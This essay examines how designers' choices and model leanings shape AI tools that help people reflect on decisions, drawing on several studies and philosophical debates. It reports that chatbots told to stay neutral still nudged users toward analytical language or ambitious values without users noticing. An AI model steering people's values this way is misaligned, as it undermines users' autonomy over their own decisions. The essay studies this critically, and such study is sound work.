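# How designers' values enter AI that helps people reflect

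## What reflection aids are and where designers' choices enter

A reflection aid helps people work out what they value or want without recommending an answer. It doesn't have to involve AI. A hospital leaflet that describes two treatments and asks the patient what matters most to them is one, and so is a careers worksheet with columns for pros and cons. Increasingly, people take such questions to chatbots, and the companies that make them have had to decide how the chatbots should respond. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and go through pros and cons.

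Unlike a reflection aid, an adviser makes recommendations. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle rapid AI progress, has drafted instructions for an AI in this role. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) says the AI should give a recommendation if the user asks for one and has supplied enough context, but should not push the user. A persuader starts from a conclusion and pushes the user to accept it, as a chatbot does when researchers prompt it to shift people's moral judgments. The same chatbot can act as a reflection aid, an adviser and a persuader at different times, so these terms describe roles more than products.

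An aid's designers are all those who set how it behaves, including the company that trains the underlying model and the author of the instructions that turn the model into a product. Designers can try to keep an aid from persuading people by telling it to watch for manipulation. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes the heuristic that it is a red flag if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not feel comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. This heuristic catches covert persuasion but misses an aid that talks at length about salary because training made salary the obvious topic, since in that case nobody is trying to influence anyone.

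### A job offer in another city

Someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay where they live now. They ask an AI what to consider, and it lays out considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) give this example in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They ran an experiment with dilemmas of this kind and point out that such an exchange can look balanced while dwelling on one side.

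Before the AI writes any of this, a designer has made many choices, if only by leaving them to the model. One is the topic. The user asks "should I take the job?", but an aid could also treat this as a question about how the couple makes decisions, or about what is wrong with the present job. Another is which considerations to mention. In the Reddit post that Rahman and colleagues adapted for their experiment, the partner likes the current city but dislikes his own job. An aid that mentions only that he likes the city presents him as a reason to refuse the offer, whereas mentioning that he dislikes his job would suggest that he might gain from moving too.

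Designers also choose the wording and order of the questions. "What would you regret not trying?" and "What would you regret leaving?" are both fair questions, but whichever comes first may shape how the user approaches the other. An aid can keep to the two options the user has named or add others, such as a delayed start, a trial period or remote work. If it asks the user to score income and the relationship out of ten and then adds the scores, it assumes that enough of one makes up for a loss of the other. The questions also reflect a moral framework, even if nobody names it. An aid can ask what the user owes their partner, which choice would leave the two of them best off, or what sort of partner they want to be, and these questions belong to rival traditions in ethics.

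Designers sometimes introduce a consideration openly. In one of Forethought's worked examples, a product manager at an online bank feels the "itch" to do something else. Forethought wants the AI to mention positive impact as one thing the person might be looking for, in case it resonates. In the scripted dialogue, the user picks meaning from a list of four motives, and the AI goes on to mention mission-driven organisations. Forethought wrote the user's lines too, so the script isn't evidence of how real people would respond. It does show how directly a designer's view of a good career can become an item on a user's list.

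Less visible choices sit in the machinery. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built a chatbot for big life decisions that offers no solutions and only asks questions. It sorts each thought the user writes down into one of four categories: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints, other people), experiential (what happened before) and other. For each category *k* it computes a score,

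$$S_k = \sum_{t_i \in k} (1 + |E_i|),$$

where each *t<sub>i</sub>* is a thought in the category and |*E<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of elaborations the user has attached to it. Suppose our job-seeker has written three thoughts about excitement and regret, with two elaborations between them, and one bare thought about moving costs. Internal scores 5, external scores 1 and experiential scores 0. With a set probability the chatbot now "explores", which means asking about the neglected category from a list of questions that the researchers wrote in advance. Otherwise it asks a follow-up about a thought that the user has left undeveloped.

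The formula rests on the opinion that good thinking spreads attention across feelings, facts and experience. Tarvirdians and colleagues call heavy attention to one category "fixation". A person for whom the relationship settles the matter would look fixated by this measure, although the researchers say they respect a user's deliberate choice to leave something out. The group's earlier framework, in *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), also scores people's reflections on seven aspects fixed in advance.

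Even without such a formula, a language model can favor a particular style of reflection. In a study of 128 people facing real decisions, half used a chatbot that kept a running profile of the user, and half used a baseline chatbot with the same language model and broad goals but no profile. The baseline group's reflections were more alike and full of analytical language. The researchers measured this by counting words against a dictionary, so the result concerns what people wrote, not what they decided.

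### Why the choices can change the answer

According to the idea of constructed preferences, people often have no finished answer before they are asked. They form the preference while answering, out of whatever the question has brought to mind. A designer's choice of questions can therefore affect which answer a person reaches, as well as how long it takes. People may still have stable values. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which changes slowly over years, from the values active during a single judgment, which respond to context and best predict the choice made at that moment. Someone who starts a chat already attached to their partner may well work out during the chat how much that attachment weighs against a raise.

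Framing can affect the result. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways, such as saying that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. For the job offer, if nine in ten of the new employer's recruits stay past their first year, the aid could report that or say that one in ten leave. Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others, as when a conversation spends six exchanges on promotion and one on the relationship.

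Emphasis is much harder to judge than framing. If someone changes their answer about an operation when "90% survival" becomes "10% mortality", they have learned no new fact about it, so the change looks like an error. But a person who changes their mind after six exchanges about promotion may have remembered something that matters to them. Whether the aid helped or distorted their thinking depends on how much attention promotion deserved, and nobody has a neutral measure of that.

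Agenda-setting comes earlier and determines which questions, considerations or options come up at all, and in what order. Political scientists have argued about it for decades. Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who prevailed in open disputes over key issues. Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method captures only one of power's two faces. People also exercise power when they keep a grievance from becoming an issue, without having to win a vote on it. The transcript of a conversation with a reflection aid has the same limitation as Dahl's method, because it records how the user answered each question but not the questions that never came up. If nobody mentions the partner's unhappiness at work, its absence from the transcript doesn't mean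 the user considered it and decided it mattered little.

A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objects that Bachrach and Baratz conflated issues that somebody covertly keeps out with issues that stay out through a general bias in the community. Either can happen in a reflection aid. A designer may have removed questions about partners from the list, or the model may seldom raise partners because of the text it learned from. The user cannot tell which, and editing the list fixes only the first problem. A tester can run the same dilemma through the software a thousand times, which is impossible with a city, and see what never appears. But the tester still needs somebody to write a list of what could have appeared.

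### CONSIDER, stage by stage

CONSIDER is a web prototype from the University of Oxford for practising disagreement on issues such as abortion. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* They explain their design choices and have published the prompts, which makes the choices unusually easy to inspect.

The tool's goal was a design choice. Some earlier chatbots aimed to move people toward the middle of an opinion scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject that aim, because a person who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the chatbot. They start instead from John Stuart Mill's argument that disagreement is valuable because an opposing view may be right, partly right, or wrong but still useful for understanding your own. So the tool argues against whatever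 its users think, and it succeeds if they come away clearer about their values, whether or not the argument persuades them.

In stage one, the user picks a topic from a curated set that includes immigration, abortion and war. Our job-seeker would probably not find a relevant topic there. The AI then asks the user to narrow the topic, for instance to whether a particular action in a particular war was justified, because the team worries that abstract talk makes a disagreement feel less real. That seems sensible, though people can hold one view about war and another about a given air strike, and the tool will work with their view of the air strike.

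In stage two, an AI agent asks for the user's core belief in their own words, the values or reasons behind it, and how strongly they hold it. It then writes a summary, which the user confirms or amends. These questions suit someone who already has a belief much better than someone still forming one. Another designer might have asked what evidence would change the user's mind. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that people who use the system repeatedly might adopt the framing and vocabulary of its summaries in place of their own, and they call the confirmation step only a partial check.

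A separate agent then generates the opponent, with core values, commitments it will not give up, specific claims and a main reason for rejecting the user's view. The team fixes this profile before the argument starts because a model that improvises the opponent may mirror the user's wording and simply reverse the user's view. The drawback is that one opponent has to represent everyone who disagrees with the user. A supporter of open immigration might face a trade unionist worried about wages or a conservative worried about tradition, and would learn different things from each. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the opponents may come from a narrow range of moral outlooks because of the documented biases of language models.

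In stage four, the structured disagreement, the agent argues from the profile, restates the user's reasoning and tries to establish whether the dispute is about facts or about which values take priority. The designers had to decide how hard the agent should press, since users may focus on winning if it never concedes and won't be challenged if it concedes readily. They also had to decide how it should handle factual claims, because it cannot look anything up. They instructed it to be curious about evidence and probe it without necessarily disputing it, so a user who cites a false statistic may well still believe it afterwards.

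The designers' values are easiest to see in the closing analysis. Several model instances read the transcript and identify points of agreement, disagreement and possible agreement. They also assess how strongly moral dimensions such as autonomy, harm and fairness featured, and how much "epistemic humility" the user showed by acknowledging uncertainty, recognising the limits of their knowledge and taking counterarguments seriously. Humility is a good quality in an argument about what a policy will do, but it is less obvious that someone who opposes torture on principle should get a worse assessment for showing no doubt about it.

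Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say that the prototype rests on norms from the liberal tradition of individual autonomy and open debate. They write that such a tool may be counterproductive where people understand disagreement or moral authority differently, and they call for designing it with diverse communities. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026, but the team has not yet measured its effects on users.

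### Pushing back on what seems wrong

People who open CONSIDER at least know that it will disagree with them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026) proposes something more like a coach, called "reflection scaffolding", and suggests starting with decisions such as whether to take a job that would mean moving cities. The system would build a psychological map of the user from journals, voice notes and conversation. It would do most of its processing off-screen, let the user do most of the talking, and offer a question or an observation when it guesses that one might help. Forethought writes that "the goal isn't to tell you what to do", but the observations include "pushing back on things that seem wrong".

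To judge that a user is wrong, the coach needs a standard. This is easy if the job-seeker has misread the salary, because the coach can correct a fact. If they said last month that they would never again put work first, the coach can remind them of that, although a designer has decided which remarks go into the map and count as commitments. But suppose they say, "I have to stay, I owe it to him." Pushing back on that requires a view about whether obligation is a good reason. Forethought's sketch already leans against obligation, since the coach is supposed to help separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want". Many people would say they should act on the second.

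Forethought's general answer is that users should decide in ways they will endorse later, and it contrasts its proposals with "fallen angels" that constrain or manipulate. Later endorsement is a better test than a user's satisfaction on the day, but it does not settle much in this case, because someone who moves may come to love the new city and someone who stays may be glad they did. The coaching will also have helped shape the person who later judges the choice. Forethought suggests that builders make a version for themselves or their friends and follow "what seems most helpful", which brings in their own standards. Its other suggestion is to collect professionals' judgments and train a model on them, which brings in the standards of the profession.

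The companies with the largest chatbots face the same difficulty. In presenting its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for both "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and giving critical feedback when appropriate. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reflect "in ways they would endorse, including about ethics". It concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions", and says that where it can't be fully neutral, it aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. This is a more modest goal than neutrality, and a company could at least check whether it has met it by asking people.

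## When a design carries its designers' values

If the makers of a reflection aid write in their documentation that it should respect users' autonomy, readers know what the makers intended, but the aid may still do something else. Its questions might lead users to a conclusion without their noticing. Even if the questions are fine, a hurried user might treat the first consideration on the screen as a verdict.

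The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes intended, realised and embodied values. Intended values are the ones the designers aimed for, and realised values are the ones that actual use brings about. A thing embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and, because of that design, using it properly serves the value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to keep out floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, however much its engineers cared about patients.

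The distinction helps designers work out what to fix. If the questions are leading, the designers have to rewrite them. If people misuse good questions, a clearer explanation may be enough. If the aid helps fluent writers much more than everyone else, an effect nobody had considered, the team has to add fairness to its aims. Such mismatches seem to be common. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, reports a significant gap between intended, embodied and realised values. One of its examples is an explanation feature that leads users to trust a system more than they should.

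Van de Poel's definition requires intention, which is a drawback when a design does unintended harm. A recommender system built to serve its customers may steadily push them into filter bubbles, but the definition implies that it doesn't embody any disregard for truth, because nobody designed it to do that. Van de Poel answers that once a harm recurs, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that if they leave it alone, it fails to embody the value it should. Other philosophers would drop intention and look at which actions a thing makes more likely. Their reason is clear in the case of reflection aids, because the user would get the same conversation from two companies that released exactly the same questions, even if one wanted users to think broadly and the other wanted long chats to improve its usage figures.

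### The argument that tools are neutral

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to say that designs carry values. Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, argues that artefacts don't contain values and that only people's uses of them are good or bad. The standard counterexample is a set of bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built low to stop buses and so keep Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt's objection would apply even if it were true, because the blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither measurement contains a racist value.

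Pitt also asks whose values a thing could hold. A football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players. If the claim that things hold values means only that engineers weigh cost against safety, Pitt thinks it is trivially true, because every human decision involves weighing something.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that people do identify values in objects, by asking what reason there could be for a feature. Bars across a city bench make little sense except as a way to stop people sleeping on it. A university that didn't care about football would have built a different stadium, and a dozen dingy bleachers would not support just any interpretation. Miller answers the charge of triviality by saying that objects last, so the bridges go on stopping buses after the attitudes behind them have changed.

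The point about lasting applies to some parts of software more than others. A designer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, so a bad question can be replaced soon after the designer's opinion changes. A leaning that a model acquired in training is more like Miller's example of the New York subway. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but it is now almost impossible to convert. Software can also reach far more people than a bridge, because the same list of questions can go to millions of people in one day.

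Pitt could accept all this and say that the values belong to the people who wrote the questions. A user trying to decide about a job has good reason to care whether a particular feature depends on a value judgment they might not share, but little reason to care whether that value is in the software or in the people who wrote it.

Miller's stadium argument suggests checking whether a different but defensible value judgment would have produced a different design. An aid that gets the tax on a salary wrong has a bug, since no sensible value judgment would justify the error. Asking one question at a time probably isn't a value-laden choice either, since designers with most sets of values would want to avoid confusing people. The chatbot Reflecti-Mate, however, steers users towards whichever kind of thought they have neglected, and someone who believes that a promise can settle a decision by itself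 would have no reason to build that feature.

Without the word "defensible", nearly every feature would count as value-laden, because a designer who wanted to hurt users would change almost all of them. The test doesn't require guessing what the designers were thinking. It also doesn't measure how strongly a feature influences people or show that the judgment behind it was bad. Somebody has to think of the alternative, which is difficult when everyone on the team shares the same assumption.

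### Four sources of slant

A reflection aid's slant can come from its designers' deliberate choices, their theory of what reflection is, their habits, or leanings the underlying model picked up in training.

Deliberate choices are the easiest to discuss because somebody can defend them. For example, Forethought has said it wants its AI to mention positive impact to people thinking about their careers. A designer's theory of reflection is harder to notice, because to the designer it feels like knowing what the product is for. A designer who thinks reflecting means weighing reasons will write questions about reasons, and may not see this as taking a side.

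Designers' values can also enter a system through habit, without anyone deciding on them. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, examined 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and asked what each would lack if its purpose were to support reflection. In 51 of them the system set the pace, and 74 supported only momentary use. Akhtar picked well-known examples, so these counts don't describe the field as a whole. Still, it seems unlikely that so many teams had decided that people should reflect quickly. Chat windows are also built out of habit for one person, sitting alone, who gets a reply within seconds. A couple deciding whether to move might do better to reflect together, or after a night's sleep.

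Designers now also pick up assumptions from AI tools. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to choose a human value and use generative AI to sketch an AI product around it. The designers worried that the tool's assumptions would pass into their concepts. For instance, if the tool favours efficiency, efficiency can become a feature of the new product without anyone arguing for it. The exercise lasted 20 minutes and ended with sketches, so it shows that designers recognise the risk but doesn't measure how often such assumptions reach a finished product.

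The case that models inherit leanings is partly theoretical. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model that learns to imitate human arguments also learns the values implicit in them, because people look for answers that are good as well as correct. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and concludes that language models have a value system whose structure can be measured and isn't just noise from the wording of prompts.

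For reflection aids, the most direct evidence is the increase in analytical language among people who used the baseline chatbot in the Reflecti-Mate experiment. Tarvirdians and colleagues told that chatbot to use neutral, non-leading questions to help users integrate "head, heart, and gut". They sorted participants into reserved, intuitive and emotional groups by how they wrote before the chat. Analytical language rose in all three groups with the baseline chatbot, by 0.17 to 0.43 on a standardised scale, but changed by less than 0.10 with Reflecti-Mate.

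Tarvirdians and colleagues also report that the baseline chatbot reduced whichever style had been dominant at the start. This finding is less convincing, because people selected for an extreme first text tend to write a less extreme second one whatever happens in between, and emotional language in the emotional group fell by the same standardised amount with both chatbots. The rise in analytical language is better evidence, though it may be due to the instructions as well as the model, since they suggested Socratic questions. The model was also small enough to run on the university's own servers, and a larger one might follow the instructions better.

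By van de Poel's definition, the slants that come from deliberate choices and theories of reflection can count as the designers' own values if they work as planned. The other two can't, because nobody designed for them. That seems to excuse habit too easily, since people can hold a value that they would disown if someone pointed it out. Miller describes how early colour film captured light skin well and dark skin badly, while photo labs calibrated their colours against a picture of a white woman. The makers may not have meant any harm, but they had acted on a view about whose faces mattered.

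Training is a harder case, because the person who writes a product's instructions may dislike the model's leanings or not know about them. But the company that trained the model is also a designer, and it chose the data and which answers to reward. A reasonable rule is that a leaning becomes a designer's own once they know about it, could change it without undue burden, and leave it in place. This fits van de Poel's duty to redesign. A leaning that an ordinary test would have revealed should also count, so that companies aren't rewarded for not looking.

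### What designers think reflection is

Tarvirdians and colleagues built Reflecti-Mate because they thought earlier aids were based on the wrong theory of reflection. They say existing systems often equate supporting reflection with supporting analytical reasoning, and treat emotion and intuition as likely sources of bias. Their chatbot asks questions such as "what does your heart want?" and invites users to recall past experiences.

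Reflecti-Mate counts other people as "external", so when someone is deciding whether to move, a partner's wish to stay goes in the same category as the cost of a removal van. For that category, Reflecti-Mate asks scripted questions about which external factors support the decision and which constraints make it difficult. A designer who thought the decision belonged to both partners would have written different questions.

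Seventy-two percent of participants agreed that Reflecti-Mate's questions helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% for the baseline, but integration is this theory's own definition of success. There was no significant difference in how many said the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts (72% for Reflecti-Mate and 79% for the baseline). The language measure has a similar problem, because it counts past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition and Reflecti-Mate asks people about their past. Ten participants across the two groups were frustrated that the chatbot only asked questions, or had expected advice.

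Another possible objection is to the idea that reflecting means inspecting one's own mind. In *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) raise it against human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use technology. They say that HCI mostly treats reflection as rational problem-solving by an individual who wants to improve, and assumes that users have time and attention to spare. Drawing on classical Daoist texts and interviews with 18 priests, scholars and practitioners, they describe reflection in terms of stillness, resonance and emergence. In this view, insight comes from being attuned to one's body, other people and the situation, and trying to force it may get in the way. They also use the idea of *wu-wei*, or effortless action.

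An aid built along these lines might ask the job-seeker nothing for a while, or suggest an evening walk with their partner through the city they may leave. Akhtar's review suggests that such designs belong to a separate tradition. It finds "two cultures" of reflective technology, one that works through the form of an object and one that guides people's thinking, and only one system that combines them. Zhu and colleagues want to add to Western approaches, not replace them. Daoism also brings its own values, and an aid designed to promote harmony could be unsuitable for someone who needs to argue with their partner.

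Designers whose aid is supposed to find out what people value also need a theory of what a value is. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used a chatbot to interview people about how an AI should respond to difficult personal questions. They treated a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice. If someone offered a political slogan, the chatbot was meant to find out what that person paid attention to when choosing. The researchers then asked participants which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and combined the answers into a "moral graph". The method may well uncover common ground between people whose slogans conflict. But someone who thinks the right thing to do is to obey a commandment, whatever else they notice, may find that the interview has recorded their view as a different one.

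Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman do specify their theory of value, which researchers often don't do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), from Google Research, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and had to infer their theories of value from what the researchers did.

### Five principles for journaling apps

In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive design rules from philosophy. They take from Aristotle the idea that a voluntary act has its source in the person who acts, and from Martin Heidegger and Don Ihde the idea that tools shape how people experience the world. They then apply five principles to six apps: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper.

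| Principle | What it asks of an app | Example from the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Let the user start the reflection and decide what it means | Mindsera automatically sums up moods, as in "25% stress and 75% frustration" |
| Calibrated responsiveness | Adjust help to the user's emotional and mental state | Replika adapts to mood but may misread it; Wysa keeps to a fixed structure |
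| Reflective ambiguity | Leave room for several interpretations | Mindsera and Rosebud show an overview straight after an entry |
| Transparency of mediation | Show how the AI reached its interpretation | Mindsera introduces its AI features but doesn't explain their reasoning |
| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | Support growth over time, in line with the user's core values | Wysa answers ongoing stress with a gratitude list by default |

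Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to always or mostly start the reflection themselves. Fifteen thought it would be very helpful for AI to expand on their entries with prompts or interpretations, and ten said the same of summaries and tags. These answers fit the principles fairly well, though the sample is tiny.

The last principle fits less well. When respondents chose their goals for journaling, 11 picked managing emotions and reducing stress, and only six picked reflecting on their values and making thoughtful decisions. Kim and colleagues warn that apps which treat reflection purely as relief may flatten it. A therapist might reasonably answer that relief is reason enough to keep a diary, and so see nothing wrong with the gratitude list. The principle therefore depends on a contestable value judgment. Kim and colleagues accept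 that their framework won't suit everybody and that what users prefer may not match what helps them in the long run. They also conclude that too much automation can erode people's agency. That may be true, but they catalogued features and asked about preferences, and neither method measures agency.

### Value-sensitive design and its critics

If designers can't avoid value judgments, they can at least make them carefully. The best-known method is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning describe in *Value Sensitive Design*. It has three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations identify whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, empirical ones study the people involved, and technical ones examine how particular features help or hinder those values. Their case studies include web cookies and informed consent, and office screens that show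 a live view of the outdoors, which may be pleasant for the office worker but raises privacy questions for people walking past.

The passers-by matter because they never chose to use the system, and the same is true of the job-seeker's partner. A team using this method would list the partner as someone the aid affects, interview couples who had moved and couples who had stayed, and check whether the software lets a user record a partner's wishes as anything more than a constraint.

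According to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, the method is based on the view that values such as dignity, justice and welfare have moral standing whether or not a particular group accepts them. Slavery, for example, isn't acceptable just because a group practises it. Cultures can still differ a great deal in how they put these values into practice.

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in 2009 that designers who start with a ready-made list of values tend to find those values. They wanted designers to start with people's lived experience. According to a University of Washington course handout, their complaint is that the method puts its three investigations in the wrong order. Defenders can reply that the method is iterative, so a team can start anywhere and return to its concepts later, and that the list is only a prompt. That is fair in principle,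 but a team with a deadline may never revise the list it started with.

Starting with interviews doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions the assumption that values are inner preferences that researchers can identify by asking. It analyses what designers are doing in conversation when an interviewer brings up values. Reflection aids also rely on asking people about their values, so the doubt applies to them as well as to the research behind them.

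Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory. A team can find out what everybody cares about and still have no way to decide which concerns ought to count, or what to do when they conflict. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren agree that designers need a theory to separate moral values from preferences, and recommend a mid-level one rather than a grand system such as utilitarianism. Value-sensitive design's commitment to dignity and justice partly answers this criticism because it rules out some preferences, but it doesn't give designers a way to weigh the job-seeker's freedom against the partner's welfare. Adopting a theory would improve most technologies, but in a reflection aid it could settle the question the user came to think about without the user knowing.

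Borning, one of the method's founders, joined the critics in 2012. Borning and Michael Muller urged researchers to be more modest about universal values, to let readers hear more from participants, and to make clear when the researchers are speaking for themselves. This advice is easy to follow, though it works best for values that the researchers know they have. The CONSIDER team comes close to following it by publishing its prompts and naming the liberal norms behind them.

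Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that AI, and machine learning in particular, needs a somewhat modified version of the method. The Reflecti-Mate baseline illustrates one reason. Its instructions named the right values and specified neutrality, but the conversations still departed from them. So even a team that has consulted everyone and written careful instructions has to read what the aid asks people, and read it again whenever the underlying model changes.

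## How raising some considerations and not others shifts people

Reading an aid's questions can show that they lean one way, but finding out how far they move the people who answer them takes an experiment. The experiments that bear on this mostly concern emphasis framing, which works by changing how much weight people give to considerations they may already know about. Political psychologists often write an attitude as a weighted sum,

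$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is how good or bad an option looks on consideration *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the weight that this consideration gets. Suppose our job-seeker scores the move at +5 for their career and −5 for their relationship. With 45% of the weight on career and 55% on the relationship, the total is −0.5 and they stay. If a conversation about promotion reverses those shares, the total is +0.5 and they go, although they have learned nothing new about the job, the city or their partner.

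A change this small reverses only decisions that were already close. But people who know what they want have little reason to open a reflection aid, so many of its users probably face close decisions.

In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people local television news about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech version were more willing to tolerate the rally, and the researchers traced the difference to how much importance viewers gave each value. In a 2015 working paper, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. A news story about public order may tell viewers about violence they hadn't heard of, which would change their beliefs about the rally as well as the importance they give to public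 order. These effects are even harder to separate in a conversation with an AI, because a chatbot that dwells on careers will usually say something new about them.

### Hearing one side or both

In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Across contexts, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on their behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames.

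Researchers usually express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.2, about 58% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, and at 0.5 about 69% do, compared with 50% if the frame had no effect.

The result for behaviour is reassuring about politics, where much else happens between reading a framed message and casting a vote, but less so about a reflection aid, which someone might use just before replying to a job offer.

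Dennis Chong and James Druckman did the best-known work on competing frames, reporting experiments in 2007 on issues such as a proposal to limit urban growth. People who heard strong frames on both sides ended up with opinions close to those of people who had heard neither. When people heard a strong frame on one side and a weak one on the other, their opinions moved towards the strong side, even if they heard the weak frame more often. Sometimes the weak frame pushed them further towards the strong side.

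"Strong" here describes a frame's effect on an audience. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) summarizes Chong and Druckman's theory, in which a strong frame uses considerations that come to mind readily and seem relevant to the issue, while a weak frame lacks at least one of these qualities. A frame about housing costs is strong because most people think of affordability when they think about housing. A frame about a controversial speaker's educational value is weaker for the general public because the people who think that way mostly work in universities. Strong frames moved opinion more even when researchers matched the frames for length, source and number of exposures.

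So an aid that gives each side three equally long bullet points may still be lopsided. "You'd earn 30% more" is easy to grasp. "You might lose the ease of an ordinary evening together" may matter more to this couple, but it's vaguer and they have to imagine it. A designer could ask a sample of people how compelling they find each point and then match the two sides. But a point can be compelling because it appeals to fear or prejudice, and matching would mean looking for an equally compelling point for the other side even when that side has worse reasons.

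### Three chatbots that made no recommendation

Political framing experiments usually give people a short text that a researcher has written to favour one side. Rahman and colleagues tested something much closer to a reflection aid. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. Three groups chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, one chatbot per group, and the fourth read a fixed text written by AI.

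In each of three rounds, every participant read a dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice for the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer while his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third came from a 23-year-old who had signed a tenancy two hours away from the family he helped to support. Each dilemma set personal interests against ties to other people, and the order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

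AI appeared only in the second round. The researchers gave all three models the same instructions, which named no values. They told the models to act as a thinking partner for participants, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". Every chat opened with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. Participants then typed whatever they liked, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The control group read about 350 words of text on the same screen, under the same "Thinking partner" label, but couldn't reply.

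The questionnaire describes people with various priorities and asks "how much like you" each one is, from 1 to 6. In each round, seven descriptions concern personal values, such as independence, enjoyment, achievement and power, and ten concern social values, such as security, tradition and care for others. The main outcome is the average personal rating minus the average social rating. Someone who averages 4.2 on the personal items and 4.5 on the social ones scores −0.3, a slight lean towards the social side.

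All four groups started on the social side. After the second round, the people who had chatted with an AI had moved further towards personal focus than the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). A person's score rises by 0.43 if they rate three of the seven personal items one point higher and change nothing else. The differences between the three models were too small to distinguish from chance.

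The shift was gone after the third round, which involved a new dilemma and no AI. The groups that had chatted then differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08. The third round took most people about six minutes, so the effect was brief, though a person could easily make a decision in that time.

Nearly all of the shift toward "personal focus" came from self-enhancement, the group of values that covers achievement and power. After a chat, participants saw more of themselves in ambitious people, but their raw ratings of caring for others hardly changed, so the data don't show that they became more selfish.

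The participants' opinions of the AI gave little sign of any of this. On average, they rated it above the midpoint on all seven measures, which included trust, likeability and the quality of its responses. Together, the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, which could well be chance in a group of 150. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest link. Still, a company that relied on satisfaction scores to find this kind of slant would probably miss it, much as most users of deliberately biased writing assistants in earlier experiments did not notice the assistants' influence.

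### What the shift can be put down to

The random assignment gives good reason to think that the chats caused the shift, but it's less clear which part of the chats did. People who chatted spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than people who read, and spending longer thinking about a stranger's career prospects may be enough to make people briefly more ambitious. The number of words people received from the model didn't predict how far they moved, so the amount of AI text is an unlikely cause. The extra time or the effort of typing replies could still explain the shift, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these from the exchange itself.

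The control text also did less than a chatbot normally does, because the researchers had it restate only the considerations already in the post. A live chatbot might suggest negotiating for remote work, or ask whether the offer will be made again. If new ideas like these caused the shift, it was due to agenda-setting more than emphasis. Emphasis is the better explanation if the chatbots mostly discussed considerations that favoured the poster's career. The researchers compared the wording and meaning of the chats with the advice people wrote afterwards, and found that people reused ideas from their own chat. They didn't measure how much of each chat concerned personal considerations and how much concerned social ones. That would be the most direct test of the emphasis explanation, and it would require only the transcripts.

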